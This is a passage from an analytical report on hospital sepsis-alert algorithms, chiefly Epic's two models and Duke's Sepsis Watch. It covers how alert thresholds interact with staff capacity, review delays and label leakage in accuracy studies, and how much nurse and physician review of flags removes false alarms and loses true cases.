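Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, turn this trade-off into a mathematical model. Each person has a probability p of requesting a visit without any alert, and an alert raises that probability by d. (In a hospital, the request may come from a colleague who is worried about the patient.) Staff can make only a limited number of visits, and if there are more requests than that, chance decides who gets one. When the algorithm flags a share q of N people, the expected number of requests is:

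Requests = N × (p + d × q)

Their example has 100 people, with p at 0.1 and d at 0.5, so a flagged person requests a visit with probability 0.6. The risk of needing care is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. Their formulas then give these results:

| Share flagged | Requests | Average risk of those requesting | True cases seen with 40 visits | True cases seen with 10 visits |
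|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 17.8 | 7.1 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 21.0 | 7.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With 40 visits available, the best policy is to flag the top 60%, which produces exactly 40 requests. Flagging the top 40% would leave ten visits unused. With only 10 visits, the best policy is to flag the top 30%, although that produces 25 requests. Ten people would request visits even without alerts, but their risk would be only average. Flagging the top 30% puts 18 high-risk people into the draw alongside seven others. Flagging more would add people at lower risk, who would begin to take visits from those at highest risk.

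In general, the hospital should flag either the share of people just large enough to fill all the visits or the share that gives the highest average risk among those requesting visits (about 29% in this example), whichever is larger. If nobody requested a visit without an alert, the hospital could fill the visits from the top of the list.

The two kinds of mistake do very unequal harm in this example. With 40 visits, moving from the top 40% to the top 60% increases the number of true cases found by 24%, whereas with 10 visits, moving from the top 40% to the top 30% increases it by only about 1%. Crowding out does serious harm only when the threshold is very low.

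### Two algorithms at NewYork-Presbyterian

Sepsis is much rarer than the condition in the example, so crowding out matters more. Chan and colleagues simulated an alert workflow with data from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant, a clinician who can treat patients, covers 200 patients in an eight-hour shift. They varied the number of patients the assistant could check from 10 to 100 and counted how many of the patients who developed sepsis within eight hours were checked. They again set p at 0.1 and d at 0.5, this time based on a clinical colleague's estimate.

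Fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. Flagging the top 40% of patients did worst when capacity was low. The hospital would need about 67% more visits to make up a 40% loss with staff alone.

With Epic's second model, the best policy at low capacity flags the top 8%, or 16 of the 200 patients. The same formula flags 40 patients when the assistant can make 40 visits and 160 when the assistant can make 100. No hospital would flag 160 of 200 patients for sepsis. That result depends on assuming that a false alarm does no harm beyond using up a visit, and that staff respond to the hundredth alert as readily as to the first. Alert fatigue makes the second assumption unlikely to hold, so the results for scarce capacity are more useful than those for ample capacity.

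The choice of algorithm also depended on capacity. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.826. A model that the team trained with XGBoost, a common machine learning method, had a lower AUROC of 0.806, but when the assistant could make between 10 and 30 visits, this model found 13.1% more true cases than Epic's on average, and up to 22.8% more. It was better at placing true cases near the top of the list, and when visits are scarce, the assistant sees only those patients. A third model, with an AUROC of 0.854, did no better than the one with 0.806. Above 40 visits, all three were nearly equal.

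The advantage is small when counted in patients. Sepsis followed within eight hours in about 0.7% of the observations, or 1.4 patients in a group of 200. Since a flagged patient has at most a 60% chance of a check, even a perfect algorithm would lead to checks on only about 0.84 of those 1.4 patients. An advantage of 22.8% would therefore mean at most one additional patient checked in about six shifts. The comparison may also favour XGBoost, because the team trained and tested it on records from the same hospitals and for the same outcome.

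AUROC can point to the wrong algorithm because it gives equal weight to every threshold, including ones that the hospital would never use. Chan and colleagues propose a replacement, Operational AUC. If staff can see a share c of all patients, and there are enough requests to fill the visits, then:

Share of sepsis cases seen = c × (p + d × sensitivity) / (p + d × q)

The numerator is the share of patients with sepsis who request a visit, and the denominator is the share of all patients who do. Operational AUC is the average of this result over the range of capacities the hospital expects, using the best threshold for each. For capacities between 5% and 15% of patients, XGBoost scored 0.39 and Epic's model scored 0.34. To calculate operational AUC, a hospital needs estimates of p and d, though rough estimates may be enough. In a test on simulated data, thresholds based on only 100 past observations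 achieved about 99% of the best possible result.

### When staff choose whom to see first

Crowding out depends on visits being assigned at random. A physician assistant with a list of scores would probably see the highest-risk people first. In the 100-person example with 10 visits, this would find 9.2 true cases, compared with 7.1 under the best threshold with random visits. The result would be the same whether the algorithm flagged 30%, 40% or everyone, so ordering the list helps much more than fine-tuning the threshold.

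Chan and colleagues tested this in the hospital simulation by assigning half or all of the visits by score. Their original threshold stayed close to the best one except at very low capacity, where it was better to flag more patients. They also report that fixed thresholds lost up to 50% at low capacity, even when all visits went to the highest scores. That is hard to reconcile with their description, because if the assistant can see only ten patients and always takes the highest scores, it should not matter how many lower-scoring patients are flagged.

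The order of real visits probably falls between random and strict. The assistant may put patients already under treatment ahead of new alerts, which would make crowding out worse. In a three-stage design, however, the nurse's review helps determine whom the physician sees, and the nurse has information that is not in the score.

In the main simulation, staff acting without an alert are no more likely to request a review for a patient about to develop sepsis than for any other patient. In practice, their requests may not be random. If staff tend to pick out the patients who are developing sepsis, their requests take fewer visits away from true cases, and the best threshold rises. The model also counts every check on a patient with sepsis as a success, so it leaves out the true cases that a reviewer examines and dismisses.

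### From flags to waiting time

A patient checked in the eighth hour of the shift counts the same in the simulation as one checked in the first. On a ward, the length of the wait matters, and it becomes long well before staff reach full capacity. Take a nurse who needs ten minutes on average to review a flag and so can review six an hour. If flags arrive at random and the length of a review varies at random too, the standard formula for a single queue gives the average time in hours from flag to finished review:

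Time = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − flags per hour)

The delay is 30 minutes at four flags an hour, one hour at five, and two hours at five and a half. At six, the queue grows without limit. Filling every available visit is the best policy in the 100-person example when capacity is ample, but it is a poor policy when an hour's delay can do harm, because the hospital needs some spare capacity to keep delays short.

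*Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2025) shows that the best threshold in a queue changes with the number of people already waiting. Each person admitted delays those who come later, so it can be right to turn away someone who would benefit. Sepsis software that followed this rule would raise its alert threshold whenever several flagged patients were waiting. But a nurse would then not know whether a patient was unflagged because of a low score or because the queue was long. Keeping the threshold fixed and sorting the waiting patients by urgency avoids this problem but does not shorten the queue.

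A higher threshold shortens the queue but can delay the flag, because a rising score takes longer to reach 18 than 9. TechTarget describes an evaluation of Epic's model in which higher thresholds made late detection worse. It may be better to turn off alerts for a group of patients whose alerts are mostly false than to raise the threshold. WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania, switched its alerts off for the period just after surgery, when vital signs often resemble those of sepsis, according to AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality. If a patient develops sepsis in that period, staff have to suspect it without an alert.

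### How review uses up lead time

An early flag is useful only if review finishes before clinicians would have acted anyway. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured how long Epic's second model flagged patients before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the median lead was 1.4 hours among the patients it correctly flagged.

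If a flagged patient waits 30 minutes for the nurse and another 30 for the physician, 24 minutes of the 84-minute median lead remain. A quarter of the patients had a lead of 36 minutes or less. Clinicians would have acted on these patients at least 24 minutes before the review finished, so the alert would not have helped. It need not delay their treatment either, as long as a clinician who suspects sepsis acts without waiting for the review. But if the nurse's queue grew from four flags an hour to five, the two stages would take 90 minutes, which exceeds the median lead. At the three other health systems in the study, median leads of 3.2 to 7.1 hours would leave at least two hours after a 60-minute review.

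At the rates that Rhee and colleagues found, a gain of 84 minutes corresponds to at most about 2.1 fewer deaths per 100 patients in shock. The lost hour reduces that gain to 24 minutes, which corresponds to at most about 0.6 fewer deaths per 100.

An hour for both human stages is realistic for a well-run hospital. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* (Westphal, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) describes a 164-bed hospital in Brazil where a nurse reviewed each alert and called a physician if sepsis seemed likely. The median time from alert to diagnosis fell from 2 hours 10 minutes, when a telephone operator passed the alerts to the nurses, to one hour the next year, when the alerts went straight to the nurses' phones. The operator had added a delay without removing any false alarms. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed.

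*Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* studied 1,559 patients with signs of infection at 24 Norwegian emergency departments. Physicians examined only 44.9% of them within the time set by their triage priority. Antibiotics were more likely to be delayed by over two and a half hours when steps such as triage, the physician's examination and monitoring were late or omitted.

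A wrong dismissal also causes delay, since staff usually recognise the sepsis later. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared how nurses responded to alerts for patients who did have sepsis. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, antibiotics came about 6.7 hours sooner when the nurse chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" than when the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". Some of that gap is probably still due to more obvious sepsis in the first group.

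### Which patients should skip a stage

Sending a flag straight to the physician also saves the wait for the nurse. Where sepsis is common and delay is dangerous, that is worth the extra false alarms for the physician. Dutta and colleagues give the share of emergency patients with sepsis at four triage levels:

| Triage level | Encounters | With sepsis | Patients per case | AUROC of the algorithm |
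|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1,245 | 18.2% | 5.5 | 0.74 |
| Emergent | 53,647 | 5.0% | 20 | 0.86 |
| Urgent | 96,182 | 1.8% | 55 | 0.88 |
| Less urgent | 25,534 | 0.1% | 851 | 0.95 |

A physician who examined every patient in the "immediate" group without the algorithm would find one case in every 5.5 patients, compared with one in every 8.7 flags overall. The group is also small, and the algorithm ranks its patients least well, so they should see a physician at once, whatever their score. In the "less urgent" group, a physician who went directly to each flag would spend nearly all of that time on false alarms, so the nurse's review is well worth the delay.

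Triage happens on arrival, so wards need a different criterion, such as shock or a high NEWS2 score. At the rates from Rhee and colleagues, removing a 30-minute stage would prevent at most about 0.75 deaths per 100 patients with sepsis and shock, and 0.2 per 100 among those without shock who score 7 or more. Faster treatment had no detectable benefit for those who scored below 7. It makes sense to send patients in shock directly to the physician and those with low scores through the full review. For patients in between, the better route depends on how busy the physicians are.

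Few of the older, manual programmes worked this way. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a review of 17 studies, found two in which a positive screen brought in the rapid response team. The protocol in Henderson treated patients on the flag alone, but skipping the nurse's review does not require that.

Hospitals can also vary the strength of the alert. Chan and colleagues simulated a system that put only a passive flag in the record for some patients and paged the nurse about those with the highest scores. They assumed that a flag would raise the chance of a check by 10 percentage points and a page by 50. When staff could handle only 20 pages per shift, choosing the thresholds for flags and pages together did much better than flagging every patient and paging for a fixed share of them.

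Another option is to keep both reviews but start some of the work before they finish. At the hospital in *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen*, a nurse with a positive screen notifies the physician and draws blood for lactate and cultures, while antibiotics wait for the physician's order. Some evidence suggests that these steps differ in urgency. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 5,072 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock in which higher mortality was associated with delays of 20 minutes for lactate, 50 for blood cultures, 100 for intravenous fluids and 125 for antibiotics. If those figures are roughly right, an hour of review is too long to wait for blood tests but may be acceptable for antibiotics in patients who are not in shock. The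 drawback is unnecessary blood tests. At the rates in the worked example, 62% of the patients tested after the nurse's review would not have sepsis, compared with 88% if nurses drew blood at every flag.

The hospital can also alert everyone at the same time. In the trial that Arabi and colleagues planned for 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the physician all received the alert. The charge nurse's mobile device sounded at once, but the physician's message appeared only when the physician opened the patient's file. Unless a nurse called, the physician might not see it for hours.

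## How accurate the screening algorithms are

Accuracy studies test only the first stage, the software. Researchers collect the scores it gave each patient, apply a case definition to the records to decide who had sepsis, and count how often a high score came before the sepsis. The results describe the alerts that reach the nurse, including false alarms that later review might dismiss. The reported sensitivity is also the highest the whole process can reach, because the nurse and doctor review only the patients the software flags.

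These studies can't show whether an alert changed anyone's treatment. Their results also depend on clinicians' orders, which help determine who counts as having sepsis and are also inputs to the algorithm. If staff can see the alerts, an alert may prompt the orders that later make the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the algorithm look more accurate. Silent mode, which hides alerts from staff, prevents only this last problem.

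### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The company's record system serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. The model is a logistic regression that adds up weighted items from the record and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

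In 2021, a University of Michigan team reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the team's own health system. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to differences in definitions. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic had answered a question of little use to a hospital, but he did not accuse it of an error in its analysis.

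Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the set-up hypothetical. It argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and that nurses and attending physicians need a higher one. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the main result. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have lowered the sensitivity below 33% and delayed the alerts. In the evaluation that TechTarget describes, clinicians acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher thresholds.

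Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have helped them most. But staff would have had to look at 6,971 flagged hospitalisations to find them, or 38 for each one.

The results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers tested the model at nine US hospitals and found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

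### How a score can repeat a clinician's suspicion

Studies can credit a model with detecting sepsis that a physician had already suspected, a problem researchers call label leakage. For example, a physician suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders cultures and antibiotics. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score may rise soon afterwards. At three o'clock, laboratory results show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the case definition. A study that compares the time the score rose with the time of onset will credit the model with nearly an hour's warning.

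In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much later scores affected the first model's measured accuracy. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan's academic medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the later scores. The treatment orders in the last row are orders for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

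| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first treatment order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital could sincerely report excellent results using the figure in the first row, which includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, the model performs no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition, so most of the model's apparently early predictions came after clinicians had begun to act.

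Leakage explains only part of the drop. Prediction is also harder earlier in a stay because the record contains less information. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, compared with a loss of 0.15 for Epic's model. So perhaps 0.06 of the loss for Epic's model reflects what it had learned from clinicians' orders, and the rest reflects the harder task.

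Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not fully solve the problem. A lactate result, for example, exists only because someone ordered the test. A hospital can, however, check how the algorithm performs before anyone places the first order for a patient.

### The second version in four health systems

Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues tested the second version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it locally: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory and MetroHealth, a safety net hospital in Cleveland. Staff saw its alerts, but they had already worked with alerts from the first version, and the rate of sepsis cases did not change after the switch, so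 it is less likely that the new alerts created the cases they appeared to predict.

To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, as defined by Sepsis-3. The number of encounters flagged per 1,000 in the table is calculated from their other figures.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
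| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged per 1,000 encounters | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Median lead before sepsis onset | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Median lead before clinicians' first order | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Early sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

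On the same encounters, the second version outperformed the first at every site and every threshold. The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%.

The alert threshold differs between hospitals. A score of 20 would flag a patient in Michigan but not at the other three sites. A hospital that copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35 could miss far more than 40% of its cases, so Wong and colleagues advise each institution to validate the model on its own patients.

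PPV does not rise consistently with AUROC across the table either. MetroHealth's false-positive rate was a third of OHSU's, but its PPV was lower because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

Some of the difference in AUROC probably comes from differences in the hospitals' patients. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, and roughly a day at Michigan and OHSU. Short emergency visits include many people with a sprained wrist or a minor infection, whom almost any score would rank below a patient with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the same effect within one hospital system, where 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters and 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

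Accuracy also varied with the patient's location. When Dutta and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it.

### How early the flags came

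Unlike the first version, the second lost little accuracy when researchers removed the scores that came after clinicians had begun to act. Wong and colleagues moved the reference time earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. The medians in the table also suggest that the warnings come early enough to be useful. At OHSU, however, the lead over clinicians was zero for at least a quarter of the patients flagged, and the median lead was 3.4 hours when measured to the first order, compared with 10.3 hours when measured to onset.

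The medians cover only the patients whom the model flagged. The other 40% got no warning. If their lead time counts as zero, the median for all sepsis cases in the study cannot exceed the lower quartile that Wong and colleagues report for the flagged patients. That quartile was 2.7 hours before onset at Michigan, 1.3 hours at OHSU, and less than an hour at Emory and MetroHealth.

The figures fall further if the excluded cases are counted. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unstable. Patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour without a blood count had no usable score, so the researchers left them out. They made up between a tenth and almost a third of all sepsis cases. Counting them as unflagged reduces the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 51% at OHSU, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

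Many of these patients were probably obviously ill on arrival, and staff may have treated them without needing an alert. An hour is also little time for any software to detect sepsis. But the algorithm does not help identify sepsis in a sizeable group of the patients who arrive with it, so a hospital has to rely on triage nurses and physicians to recognise them.

### Counting patients or counting scores

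The PPVs of 13% to 26% are per encounter. The researchers counted a success if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis, even days earlier. When they instead judged every score separately, by whether sepsis followed within the next four hours, the PPV was 2% at three sites and 4% at Emory.

Both calculations used the same model and thresholds. If a patient's score goes above the threshold at 8 a.m. and stays there until sepsis develops at 8 p.m., counting by encounter gives one correct flag. Counting by score gives 48 flags, of which the 16 in the last four hours before onset are correct and the other 32 are false. A patient without sepsis who stays above the threshold for a whole day counts as one false alarm by encounter and 96 by score. Sepsis is also far less likely to begin in any given four hours than at some point in a stay.

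The results for longer periods confirm this. With 12 hours instead of four, PPV was 3% to 5%, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 flagged scores for each one followed by sepsis. When the period covered the rest of the hospital stay, PPV rose to between 13% and 26%, or four to eight flagged scores for each such score. Wong and colleagues suggest that the longer period suits steps such as adding the patient to a watch list. The shorter period is more relevant to a hospital that wants a nurse to go to the bedside immediately.

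Sensitivity also changes. Although 60% of patients who developed sepsis scored above the threshold at some point, only 25% to 44% of their scores in the four hours before sepsis were above it. A patient can score above the threshold in the morning and below it by the afternoon, when sepsis is close.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even wider gap. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model in silent mode, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. At a threshold of 25, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% when judged by patient, but 0.62 and 4% when each score was judged over the next eight hours.

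Wong and colleagues had found score-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. The lack of local training may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. High scores and new sepsis cases both cluster soon after arrival, so when all hours are pooled, ranking new arrivals above patients on their fourth day raises an algorithm's measured accuracy. Comparing patients at the same hour removes this effect.

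Tuttle and colleagues argue that accuracy by patient tends to overstate a model's performance. In their data, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours and those with sepsis for 6.8 days, and a short stay leaves little time for a false alarm. The bias can also go the other way. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. When the researchers matched the length of observation in patients with and without sepsis, accuracy by highest score went up. Before the matching, patients without sepsis had probably been observed for longer, which gave the software more opportunities to give one of them a high score by chance.

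### Silencing repeat alerts

Hospitals commonly silence further alerts for some hours after the first to avoid paging a nurse every 15 minutes about the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause and found that it substantially reduced alerts at all four sites, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

How much the pause harms detection depends on when the first alert comes. In the Boston data, 13.6% of scores from the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later scores. A patient who arrives at 9 a.m. with a racing pulse may therefore trigger an alert at once, and the nurse finds nothing alarming. If sepsis develops at 4 p.m., the software can't send another alert until 5 p.m. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour pause to their score-by-score analysis, the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

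That figure makes the pause look worse than it may be in practice, because the nurse did receive an alert about the patient at nine. If that alert leads to repeated checks through the day, later alerts add little. If the nurse wrongly dismisses it and nobody returns, the pause leaves the patient unchecked for several hours. A hospital could reduce this risk by allowing a new alert during the pause if the score rises sharply.

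### One model under three definitions

In Dutta and colleagues' silent test of the second version, the same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 when sepsis was defined by SEP-1, 0.89 by Sepsis-3 and 0.85 by the Adult Sepsis Event.

Timing is one likely reason. Patients met the Adult Sepsis Event definition a median of 1.7 hours after arrival, compared with 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 5.8 for SEP-1, and the software has less data early in a stay. The median lead time before onset rose in the same order, from 1.4 hours for the Adult Sepsis Event to 3.4 for Sepsis-3 and 4.5 for SEP-1. Another likely reason is that SEP-1 relies on abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, which the model uses as inputs.

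The software had its highest AUROC, 0.94, when sepsis was defined by SEP-1, but its PPV under that definition was only 6.8%, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3 for the same patients. The PPV was lower because fewer than half as many encounters met the SEP-1 definition.

The evidence on leakage is less clear here. For Sepsis-3, removing the scores that came after the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUROC, but removing those after the first lactate order cut it from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, partly supports this conclusion, as it rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

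The lactate analysis may have left a sicker set of patients, among whom sepsis is more common and who are harder to rank against each other. If so, part of the drop to 0.75 is unrelated to leakage. The drop still matters, because clinicians often order lactate because they suspect sepsis, and 0.75 is the more cautious estimate of how well the model ranks patients whom nobody has begun to investigate.

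A fixed threshold can also produce different error rates in different groups of patients. At Tuttle and colleagues' threshold of 25, the false-positive rate was 0.8% among patients younger than 34 and 32% among those older than 69. At the higher rate, nurses on a geriatric ward would be checking about a third of the patients who do not have sepsis. The software detected 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older. Results differed much less by sex and race, both in this study and in the four health systems.

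### Sepsis Watch at four emergency departments

Duke University has used its own algorithm, Sepsis Watch, since November 2018. It is a neural network that uses the sequence of a patient's measurements as well as the latest values. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The model was trained on data from Duke patients from 2014 and 2015, and the researchers did not retrain it. Its AUROC was still between 0.906 and 0.960.

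The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the alert volumes. The software scored patients hourly for up to 36 hours, with an eight-hour pause after each alert, and an alert counted as correct if the patient met the sepsis criteria within 12 hours. These are the results at a threshold of 0.6 on the model's scale from 0 to 1:

| Emergency department | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Alerts per day |
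|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 84% | 19.5% | 29 |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 82% | 18.6% | 12 |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 91% | 12.8% | 3 |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 86% | 17.9% | 3 |

Green has the highest AUROC and the lowest PPV. AUROC, unlike PPV, does not depend on how common sepsis is, and Green had about 94 patients without sepsis for every patient with it. An AUROC of 0.960 means that a patient without sepsis outscores a patient with it 4% of the time, so on average nearly four of those 94 patients rank above each patient with sepsis. The model ranks patients less accurately at Akron City, but only about two patients without sepsis rank above each patient with it, because there are only 25 patients without sepsis per case.

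These AUROCs do not prove that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's second version. The Ohio study defined sepsis as two SIRS criteria plus organ damage and a blood culture order. That definition is close to SEP-1, on which Epic's model reached 0.94 in Massachusetts. Valan and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour. They measured the average lead, 3.7 to 5.3 hours at this threshold, against the time patients met those criteria, not the time of clinicians' first orders. Since the model uses medicines and test results, some of that lead may reflect care that clinicians had already started.

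The Akron City figures allow a comparison between nurse review and a higher threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the alerts from 29 to 14 a day and raises the PPV to 25.8%, but lowers sensitivity to 55%. This removes about 13 false alarms a day and loses two true cases a day. The worked example assumes that a nurse recognises 90% of true cases and wrongly passes on 20% of false alarms. At those rates, a nurse reviewing the original 29 alerts would remove about 19 false alarms a day and lose slightly more than one true case every two days.

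## What nurse and physician review adds and loses

In the worked example, the nurse and physician together remove 98% of the algorithm's false alarms and lose about 15% of the true cases it flagged, but these rates are assumptions. To measure them, researchers have to count true cases and false alarms both before and after someone reviews the flags, and few have done so.

Four studies come close. Meurer and colleagues studied emergency patients aged 70 or older, and *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* (Hwang, Bond and Powell, 2020), a review of ten studies, reports their results. *A two-stage clinical decision support system for early recognition and stratification* (Amland, Lyons and colleagues, 2015) followed 2,620 adults at a US community hospital. *Comparison of Two Sepsis Recognition Methods in a Pediatric Emergency Department* (Balamuth, Alpern and colleagues, 2015) analysed 19,524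 visits to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia by children with a fever or a low temperature. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (Mustafa, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,922 admissions. Some of the counts in this table were calculated from published percentages.

| | False alarms before and after review | Share removed | True cases before and after review | Share lost |
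|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meurer and colleagues | about 110, then 12 | 89% | 28, then 9 | 68% |
| Amland and colleagues | 113, then 15 | 87% | 304, then 246 | 19% |
| Balamuth and colleagues | 3,220, then 66 | 98% | 81, then 60 | 26% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 595, then 30 to 60 | 90–95% | 64, then at most 30 | at least 53% |

Reviewers removed nearly all the false alarms in every study, but they also missed more true cases than assumed in the example. The studies mostly measure physician review, and none gives separate error rates for a nurse who decides which flags to pass on.

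### Physicians who confirm or dismiss an alert

Meurer and colleagues tested an alert that went off when a patient met two SIRS criteria. It paged a study coordinator, who asked the attending physician whether the patient had sepsis. The alert alone had a sensitivity of 33.3% and a specificity of 78.0%. Requiring the physician's confirmation raised specificity to 97.6% but lowered sensitivity to 10.7%, so it lost about two thirds of the true detections.

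This is the worst loss in the table, and it is based on very few patients. Hwang and colleagues give the sample size as 84, but that is probably the number of patients with sepsis, out of a total of around 580, because the two sensitivities match 28 and 9 patients out of 84. With only 28 true detections, the 95% confidence interval for the share lost runs from about half to four fifths. The study included only admitted patients who had arrived on weekdays between 3 a.m. and 9 p.m.

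In Amland and colleagues' study, the hospital's software sent each alert to a designated nurse, who had five minutes to contact a provider (a physician or other clinician who can prescribe). The provider then had 15 minutes to assess the patient and complete a form at the bedside. The median time from alert to assessment was 19 minutes, just within the 20 minutes allowed for the two steps, and providers finished three quarters of the assessments within an hour.

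The alert had a sensitivity of 72%, a specificity of 95% and a PPV of 73%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 81% and a PPV of 94% for the providers' assessment, and describes this as an increase in accuracy. The PPV did increase, but the 81% is the share of the 304 flagged cases that providers confirmed, and excludes the 116 cases that the alert missed. Together, the two stages found 246 of the 420 cases, or 59%.

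Even the 81% is too high. Providers bypassed the form for 47 of the 417 flagged patients, and the published percentages imply that the analysis counted all 47 as correct decisions. It counted about 30 of them, who had a culture and antibiotics, as confirmed cases and the other 17 as correct dismissals. Without the bypassed alerts, providers dismissed 84% of the false alarms and 21% of the true cases.

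A larger problem is that the study counted a patient as a true case if they had at least one culture and at least one antibiotic. Clinicians order both when they suspect infection, so a provider who confirmed an alert and then treated the patient, or dismissed it and ordered nothing, was right by definition. This probably makes the providers look more accurate than they were, because nobody checked whether the untreated patients had sepsis.

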